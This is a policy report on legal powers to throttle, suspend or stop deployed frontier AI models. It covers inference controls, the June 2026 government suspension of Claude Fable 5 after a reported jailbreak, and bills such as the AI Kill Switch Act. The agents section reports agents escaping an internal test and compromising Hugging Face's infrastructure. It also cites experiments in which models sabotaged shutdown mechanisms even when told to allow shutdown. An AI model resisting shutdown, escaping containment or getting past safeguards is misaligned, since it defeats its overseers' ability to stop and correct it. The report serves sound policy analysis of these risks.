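# Designing legally mandated throttling and suspension powers for deployed AI systems

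## What can be slowed or stopped in a deployed AI system

Throttling and suspension powers let a public authority make a company slow, restrict or stop an AI model that people are already using. They concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which lawmakers usually define by a threshold for the cost or computing power of training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a US executive order since revoked and the UK's emerging non-statutory code. All of them apply to training and none to inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks. A power to stop a model in use acts on inference, so its reach depends on who runs the model and where.

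A trained model consists of its weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes these as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy of the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers and sells access to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Some models never leave the company that trained them.

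### From the user's application to the servers

When someone types a question into a bookkeeping program with an AI assistant, the program sends it over the internet to the model developer's API, the interface through which outside software reaches the model. The request includes a key that identifies the bookkeeping software company as the paying customer. The developer's systems check the key, count the request against the customer's quota, screen the text and pass it to the servers that hold the model's weights. The servers compute an answer, which goes through another screen before it returns to the program. The operator can intervene at each of these steps.

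If a bookkeeping company builds its product on a developer's AI model, withdrawing the company's access key cuts off the company and everyone who uses its product. Cutting off one bad user is harder, because the developer may not know who that user is. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response plan for AI developers, notes that identifying these second-order users may require identity checks and data sharing between companies.

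Throttling means reducing how much or how fast people may use a model without stopping it, and operators can do this through quotas. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the standard allowance for the Claude Fable 5 family runs from 4,000 to 13,000 requests a minute, depending on the customer's tier, with separate limits on the amount of text going in and out. Requests over the limit return an error. Customers who reach a monthly spending cap, $500 on the lowest standard tier, can't use the service again until the next month. As Ansari points out, an operator can change quotas without building anything new. But quotas only limit volume, and some harmful uses need few requests. A deep cut would hurt a firm that processes invoices in bulk more than an intruder who needs a few hundred requests. An order that barred only new requests would also let work already accepted continue, and Anthropic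 lets customers on its highest standard tier keep up to 500,000 batch requests queued.

Operators can also restrict a system by region, though crudely. Ansari describes an Anthropic setting that confines processing to the United States but does not identify users. When a US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

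The screens allow a narrower intervention because they can block one subject without affecting the rest of the service. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that sort requests by content, which diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The weaker model served as a fallback, meaning an older or weaker model, or another system, that takes over when an operator restricts the first. Screens fail when someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

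According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems that remain inside data centres is relatively straightforward technically.

Ansari reviewed twenty inference controls at four large vendors and found that fifteen already have a commercial basis, including access control, filtering, rate limits and procedures for suspending customers. The vendors use them to bill customers, allocate capacity, deal with abuse and retire old models. The controls work when the operator cooperates, but Ansari rates none of the twenty adequate against an uncooperative operator with the resources of a state. An authority would therefore rely almost entirely on companies to operate the controls.

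### Resellers and gateways

Many businesses buy a model from a cloud company instead of its developer, and the contract between the cloud company and the developer determines which of them can slow or stop it. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, does not share it with the developer, and may decide on its own to suspend a customer. AWS also takes responsibility for incident response in Bedrock itself. If these descriptions are accurate, an order addressed only to Anthropic would affect the copies on Bedrock only if Amazon cooperated.

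Customers of Microsoft Foundry can use Claude inside Microsoft's Azure cloud and pay Microsoft for it, but Anthropic operates the inference, as Anthropic explained in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. AWS also sells a second product, Claude Platform on AWS, and leaves its rate limits to Anthropic. Who can slow or stop a model can therefore depend on which product the customer chose, even when the model and the cloud company are the same. An official drafting an order at short notice would need to know already which company can do this for each product.

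Gateways are services further down the chain that pass requests on to models from many developers. One of them, Vercel's AI Gateway, cut off Fable 5 for all its users after the June order but left other Anthropic models available, according to Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*. Its customers can also name fallback models in advance, as Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* explains, so an application can keep running on a different model.

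Businesses at the end of the AI supply chain have the least control over the model. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, said most lack the technical means to intervene in it. Some now ask vendors for a contractual ability to stop it.

### Copies beyond the developer's reach, and models nobody outside can see

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer shut the model down. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and verifying that someone has deleted a copy is an unsolved problem. An authority could order a cloud company to stop serving an open-weight model, or a website to stop distributing it, but copies already on private machines would keep running. O'Brien and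 colleagues exclude open-weight models from their plan because they consider its restrictions largely unenforceable for such models. Ansari sees control of the chips as the only fallback for a model running on a private machine with no network supervisor.

Once a model's weights are published or leaked, its developer can no longer decommission what others build with them, according to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). Even for a hosted model, shutdown can therefore only mean stopping all inference that the operator controls, which never guarantees that the model has stopped running everywhere.

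A developer can easily stop a model it uses only internally, without affecting customers. But outsiders have no way to tell whether it has done so, since customers wouldn't notice if the model kept running. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends monitoring inference by any developer that has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, whether or not the model has been released, and watching for theft of the weights.

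Lawmakers have not clearly provided for models that a company uses only internally. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US Congress on July 23, 2026, covers a company only if it makes its technology available to third parties through an interface, a hosted service or something similar. A developer that served no outsiders would seem to fall outside the bill. The text is less clear about a company that sells one model and keeps another for its own staff.

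### Agents

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running code, browsing or moving files, sometimes for hours and often in systems that belong to someone else. Perez distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. When asked to send an email, the model only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends it. Somebody can therefore halt the agent by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces next.

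Suspending an AI agent can require several parties to act at different points. The developer can stop inference, but usually the customer controls the agent's passwords and outside services control its accounts. Stopping inference does not end programs the agent has already started on rented servers, and any stolen passwords still work. If the customer has set up a fallback model, it may continue the task.

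According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out onto the open internet during an internal test in July 2026, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, an authority with the power to order a shutdown would not have known who should receive the order.

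Agents may also interfere with a shutdown. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Perez cautions that such tests are stylised and that models often identify the scenario as a possible test; in a benchmark built from realistic, benign scenarios, the rate was about 16 percent. Both rates are too high to rely on instructing the model, so the shutdown has to operate through something the agent cannot alter.

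### Duties, orders and degrees

The AI Kill Switch Act combines two legal instruments that can exist separately. A capability duty requires a company to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down its model. An order power lets an authority require the company to do so. Subsection (b) contains the duty, and subsection (c) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order after determining that a covered incident has occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, also presents the two separately.

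Without the duty, a power to order stops can produce a far wider stop than anyone asked for, as the June order about foreign nationals did. A law that imposes only the duty leaves the decision to the company, which stands to lose money and customers by stopping. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer that withdraws a model as a precaution may fall behind one that does not.

Suspension, which lies between throttling and shutdown, stops access for some or all users for a time, with the possibility of restoring it. *Deployment Corrections* describes two hypothetical cases, one of throttling and one of suspension. In the first, a company has raised the number of prompts customers may send per hour, and agents built on its model are found taking part in a campaign to destabilise a small country and in the theft of chip designs. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical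 customers it has listed beforehand, such as emergency services, and lifts that limit some months later. In the second, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a hosted one and extract, among other things, a process for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping its trusted customers connected but concludes that the attackers could break into their accounts, so it suspends access for all users until it has repaired and tested the model.

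A suspension that broad still differs from a shutdown, because the company can keep running the model internally. Engineers repairing a safeguard need a working model to test it on. Rozenshtein made a similar point about the June order, warning that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem.

Drafters can easily lose these distinctions. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act say companies would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut" down AI systems. But the bill's text requires companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut systems down. Throttling appears only in a list of graduated measures that the Secretary must consider requiring.

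### False alarms and missed emergencies

An authority with the power to throttle or suspend a deployed AI system can make two kinds of error. It can use the power when no emergency justifies it, which is a false alarm, or use it too late or not at all in a real emergency, which is a missed emergency.

Perez finds that both errors, missing an emergency and stopping without cause, can occur even with a control as simple as the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button needlessly is also dangerous, because an abrupt halt can injure riders. With AI, the same trade-off affects far more people. O'Brien and colleagues expect that in some industries,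 shutting down a model could itself cause deaths or serious economic damage. Requiring less evidence before a stop makes a missed emergency less likely but a false alarm more likely, and getting better evidence usually takes time.

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes this sound like an engineering task, when most of the remaining decisions belong to lawmakers. They have to choose the trigger, which is the event, measurement or finding that allows or requires the authority to act. They also have to name who gives the order and who can overturn it, and specify which steps short of shutdown a company must have ready. Someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is, or at least which is worse. The law also needs conditions for restoring the service, including who checks that the fault is gone.

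Stock exchanges and power grids have worked under similar rules for decades. An exchange's circuit breaker halts trading for a set time when prices move by a set amount. Grid operators use load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some electricity users to keep the rest of the grid running. Both are useful comparisons because they quickly stop a service that many people depend on, follow written rules, and have a long track record. The comparison is weakest at the trigger, because an exchange can measure prices and a grid operator can measure frequency, but no single instrument provides a comparable measure of the danger from an AI model.

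## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government received a report that someone had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and it had to judge the danger in about a day. Its order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, from every customer. No government order had taken a widely used frontier model out of service before.

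Anthropic had released both models on June 9, three days earlier. They share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers can exploit them.

### From the launch to the letter

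The US government had access to Fable 5 before the public did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of forbidden uses. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

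Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed the events leading to the suspension from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by 10 pm.

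Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani) reports that a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in that dispute in August, while *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists a related case as still open in November. There was also friction over who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was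 pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. Lutnick did not order Anthropic to switch either model off, and on a literal reading of the letter, an American in the United States could have gone on using Fable 5.

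Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. An operator can at least estimate where a request comes from, but the order also restricted access by nationality, so it covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Business customers would have had to check the nationality of their own staff and users as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also attributes the problem to the order taking effect immediately.

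The government may have wanted a general suspension from the start. It had asked for a withdrawal before it sent the letter, and an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Export law gave Commerce a way to restrict foreigners' access, which led to a general suspension because Anthropic could not identify which users were foreign.

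### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* identifies him as a former White House AI czar who was by then co-chairing the president's panel of science advisers. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or pull the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

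Anthropic said that a narrow jailbreak had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said that other public models could find the same ones without any bypass, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Axios reported that Anthropic officials made the same case in their calls before the order.

Both accounts can largely be true, although Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that they cannot. A company that considers a flaw trivial may well refuse to withdraw its main product over it, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. The real dispute is over how serious the flaw was and whether Anthropic had the time and information to repair it. Ninety minutes was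 probably enough time for a withdrawal, but not for much more.

Most of the published evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the problem was, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The company later ran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic did not mention in its statement of June 12. Every model the company tested could write such code too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

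Others came to similar conclusions. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that Amazon had found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and judged that the prompts were meant for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic had asked Moussouris for the assessment, so it was not fully independent.

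The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards in place in June and the improved ones Anthropic built afterwards. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic said CAISI had agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had alarmed the administration. Krikorian writes that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing while the order was carried out.

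The government had reason to worry. As the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so anyone who could easily remove them would have something close to Mythos. An official who heard on a Thursday that Amazon had bypassed the safeguards could not be sure how much the method could unlock. Anthropic's tests cover what Amazon's researchers obtained with it, which is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have obtained.

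The order's terms suggest concern about foreign access more than about a single jailbreak of Fable 5. The jailbreak does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected organisations. Taken literally, the order also would not have kept a jailbroken Fable 5 from criminals who were American citizens. The dispute over the Glasswing list may have mattered as much as Amazon's report.

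### The legal basis

Commerce's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations, which normally work from published lists of controlled items. In 2025 a Biden-era rule briefly put model weights on the list, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule. So in June 2026, Fable 5 did not obviously fall under any listed item.

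Commerce instead used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new rule involves. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had applied to all foreign nationals everywhere.

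Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the military intelligence concern some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

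Commerce relied on the deemed export rule to reach people inside the United States. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. The rule fits a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights, but it fits a customer much less well, because the customer sends a prompt and gets back an answer while the weights stay on the server.

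The main legal dispute is whether that exchange is a "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't, since the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count. Mayer Brown also cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as not an export and were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

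The government's position could still be defended in two ways. The first relies on distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of this, and Commerce could argue that access on that scale amounts to handing over the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which engineers can do with great effort, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule.

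Rozenshtein suggests the other theory, which treats the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. Those items include equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped someone build an attack tool might count as technology. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter placed the requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

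Lawyers differ on how legally weak the order was. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework at least facially plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". The remote-access argument is probably the hardest for Commerce to answer, because the bureau's own published opinions support it.

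The order also went through little formal process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed it and that "is informed" letters did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it resulted from an evaluation of the risks.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington, DC, on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company said it had a contractual right to Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have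 made the case moot. There is no public report of a ruling, dismissal or withdrawal, so the question of remote use remains open.

### How access returned

Mythos 5 partly returned on June 26, after two weeks of talks. A second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. According to Bove, the list covers more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

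Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded in the final letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

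### Effects on customers, security teams and allies

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available, which reduced the disruption for customers who could switch. Resilient Cyber reported that some businesses began moving to cheaper open-weight models, though they might have done so for the lower price alone. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access somewhat later than Anthropic's direct customers, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and some users complained that it performed worse than before. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

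Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter, organised by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, that called on the administration to reverse the order. They feared that developers would remove abilities that defenders use to find and repair flaws. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. That figure illustrates what such a model can do for defenders, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much repair work the suspension delayed.

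Allied governments had little warning of the suspension and no say in it. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that many were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Hendrix also cites a US security memorandum, issued a week before the order, under which no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The partial restoration of access on June 26 covered only US organisations, and on June 30 Anthropic was still discussing access for its partners abroad.

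Other developers took notice of the suspension. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at [its] disposal" if they stay out of the government's voluntary pre-release model reviews.

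### What the order lacked

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. On June 10, two days before the letter, Amodei published an essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential", that called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. Amodei wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if testing showed it was unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

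The order met few of those conditions. Commerce had published no standard for how capable a model, or how weak a safeguard, would justify a restriction, so other developers could not tell whether their models were at risk. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the department had held all models to the same standard. One of the four was Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

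Anthropic also received no written evidence that it could rebut. Lutnick's letter named a category of risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence, but gave no supporting facts. Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order, and an outside expert could assess the claim only because Anthropic shared that report.

The restriction was to last "until further notice", and officials gave different accounts of what would end it. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the government's own systems hardened first, perhaps within a few weeks. In the end Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk and Anthropic's promises about future conduct. A company trying to restore access to its model would have needed to know which of these would end the restriction.

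Finally, Commerce used a legal instrument based on nationality to address a faulty safeguard. It could have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique, or restricted Fable 5 while letting organisations it trusted keep using Mythos 5. The June 26 letter allowed trusted US organisations to use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed restricted, but it came two weeks late, even though the government had approved a list of trusted Mythos users before the suspension began.

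## Which laws and bills contain a power to stop a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model under the EU's AI Act. In the United States, Congress has not passed any of the bills that would create an express power of this kind. The Commerce Department relied on export law in June, but whether that law covers remote use of a model is still disputed.

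### California's vetoed duty and its return

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required developers to have a "full shutdown" capability before they began training a covered model. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant halting training and stopping every copy and derivative under the developer's control, but not copies held by others.

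According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, SB 1047 also required safety protocols and third-party audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and set up a new agency, the Board of Frontier Models. The developer had to be able to stop its model, but no agency could order it to do so. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order a stop.

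Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He then convened a working group, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law relies on transparency, requiring large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per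 violation.

SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. While the bill was in the Assembly, the committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, and stressed in its analysis that this was "a disclosure requirement only". California can learn within a day that a model has become an imminent threat, but SB 53 gives the state no power to order the model stopped.

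Governor Newsom now wants California to have the power to stop a model. In September 2026 he ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws and asked a group of experts how the state and the companies could make sure that a dangerous model could be shut down. Their report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's proposals would require companies to develop verified containment protocols for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California would also set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

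These recommendations go further than the bill Newsom vetoed because they include a power to issue orders as well as the duty. They need legislation to take effect, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Voters could in principle create a similar power. The California Legislative Analyst's Office has described a proposed ballot initiative for a state commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a model's capabilities.

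A state shutdown order would have effects well beyond the state. Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in California, and a California order to stop all inference would also cut off users in Texas and France. Legislators could limit the order to users in California, but operators have only crude ways to restrict access by region, and a dangerous model would keep running for everyone else.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

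The AI Kill Switch Act, the federal bill that combines a capability duty with an order power, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on November 18, wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

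The bill before the U.S. Congress sets one test for the technology and another for the company. The technology must be an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. The company must operate that technology, or a system that incorporates it, and offer it to third parties through an interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

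The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" in the bill means a single model, the law would not have covered Fable 5 in 2026, however many people used it. If the phrase means all of a company's models above the cost threshold, this gap would not exist. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the first is at least as close to its wording.

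Changes in the price of computing could also affect which models the $100 million threshold covers. If cloud prices halved, training that once cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and the model might no longer qualify. The Secretary could correct both problems, since the bill requires the department to update the two definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

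The bill may also cover large cloud companies. Amazon would seem to meet the definition if it earned $500 million a year from running other developers' models on Bedrock. An authority could then order Amazon to stop the copies of Anthropic's models that Anthropic cannot reach.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that gave it much of its urgency, because it covers only models offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, but as Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. One could argue that the test ended once the agents escaped onto the internet, but the model was still unreleased.

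The bill also leaves out most open-weight models. A developer that publishes weights may not be offering a "hosted service" or anything like one, and may earn little from the model directly. However, the Secretary must, when updating the definitions, consider how developers make weights available.

### Its duty, its orders and its fines

The capability duty would not bind any company until the Secretary issued a rule, which is due within 90 days. Covered companies would then need working suspension and shutdown controls and would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The bill does not delay the order power in this way. During the first months, the Secretary could therefore issue an order to a company that had not yet built the narrower controls, and the company might respond with a general suspension, as happened with Commerce in June.

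An order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could require any action the duty covers. The Secretary could issue one only after finding that a covered incident had already occurred, which is a demanding condition for an emergency power.

A company that violated the Act could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The Secretary would first have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing, and would weigh factors such as culpability, good faith and whether the company reported the violation itself. Small or technical violations would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovery. The Attorney General could also seek other relief in court, which might matter more than the fines if a company refused to stop.

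The maximum fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year. It would ruin a company that only just meets the revenue threshold and earns about $1.4 million a day from its models. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its models would take in more each day than the fine, before costs. The fine alone would not make defiance unprofitable for that company, though it would still have other strong reasons to obey, including its government contracts and its reputation.

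Apart from exempting companies' confidential submissions from state freedom-of-information rules, the bill does not override state AI laws, so California could pass its own shutdown law. A developer might then receive different orders from the state and federal governments about the same incident, and the bill has no rule for which order would prevail.

### The FRONTIER Act reaches unreleased models

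The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would close the largest gap in Lieu's bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July as a general oversight law for frontier developers, with audits, incident reports and licensed outside evaluators. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under this power, the Secretary could have acted against the unreleased model OpenAI was testing in July, provided the risk met the bill's definition.

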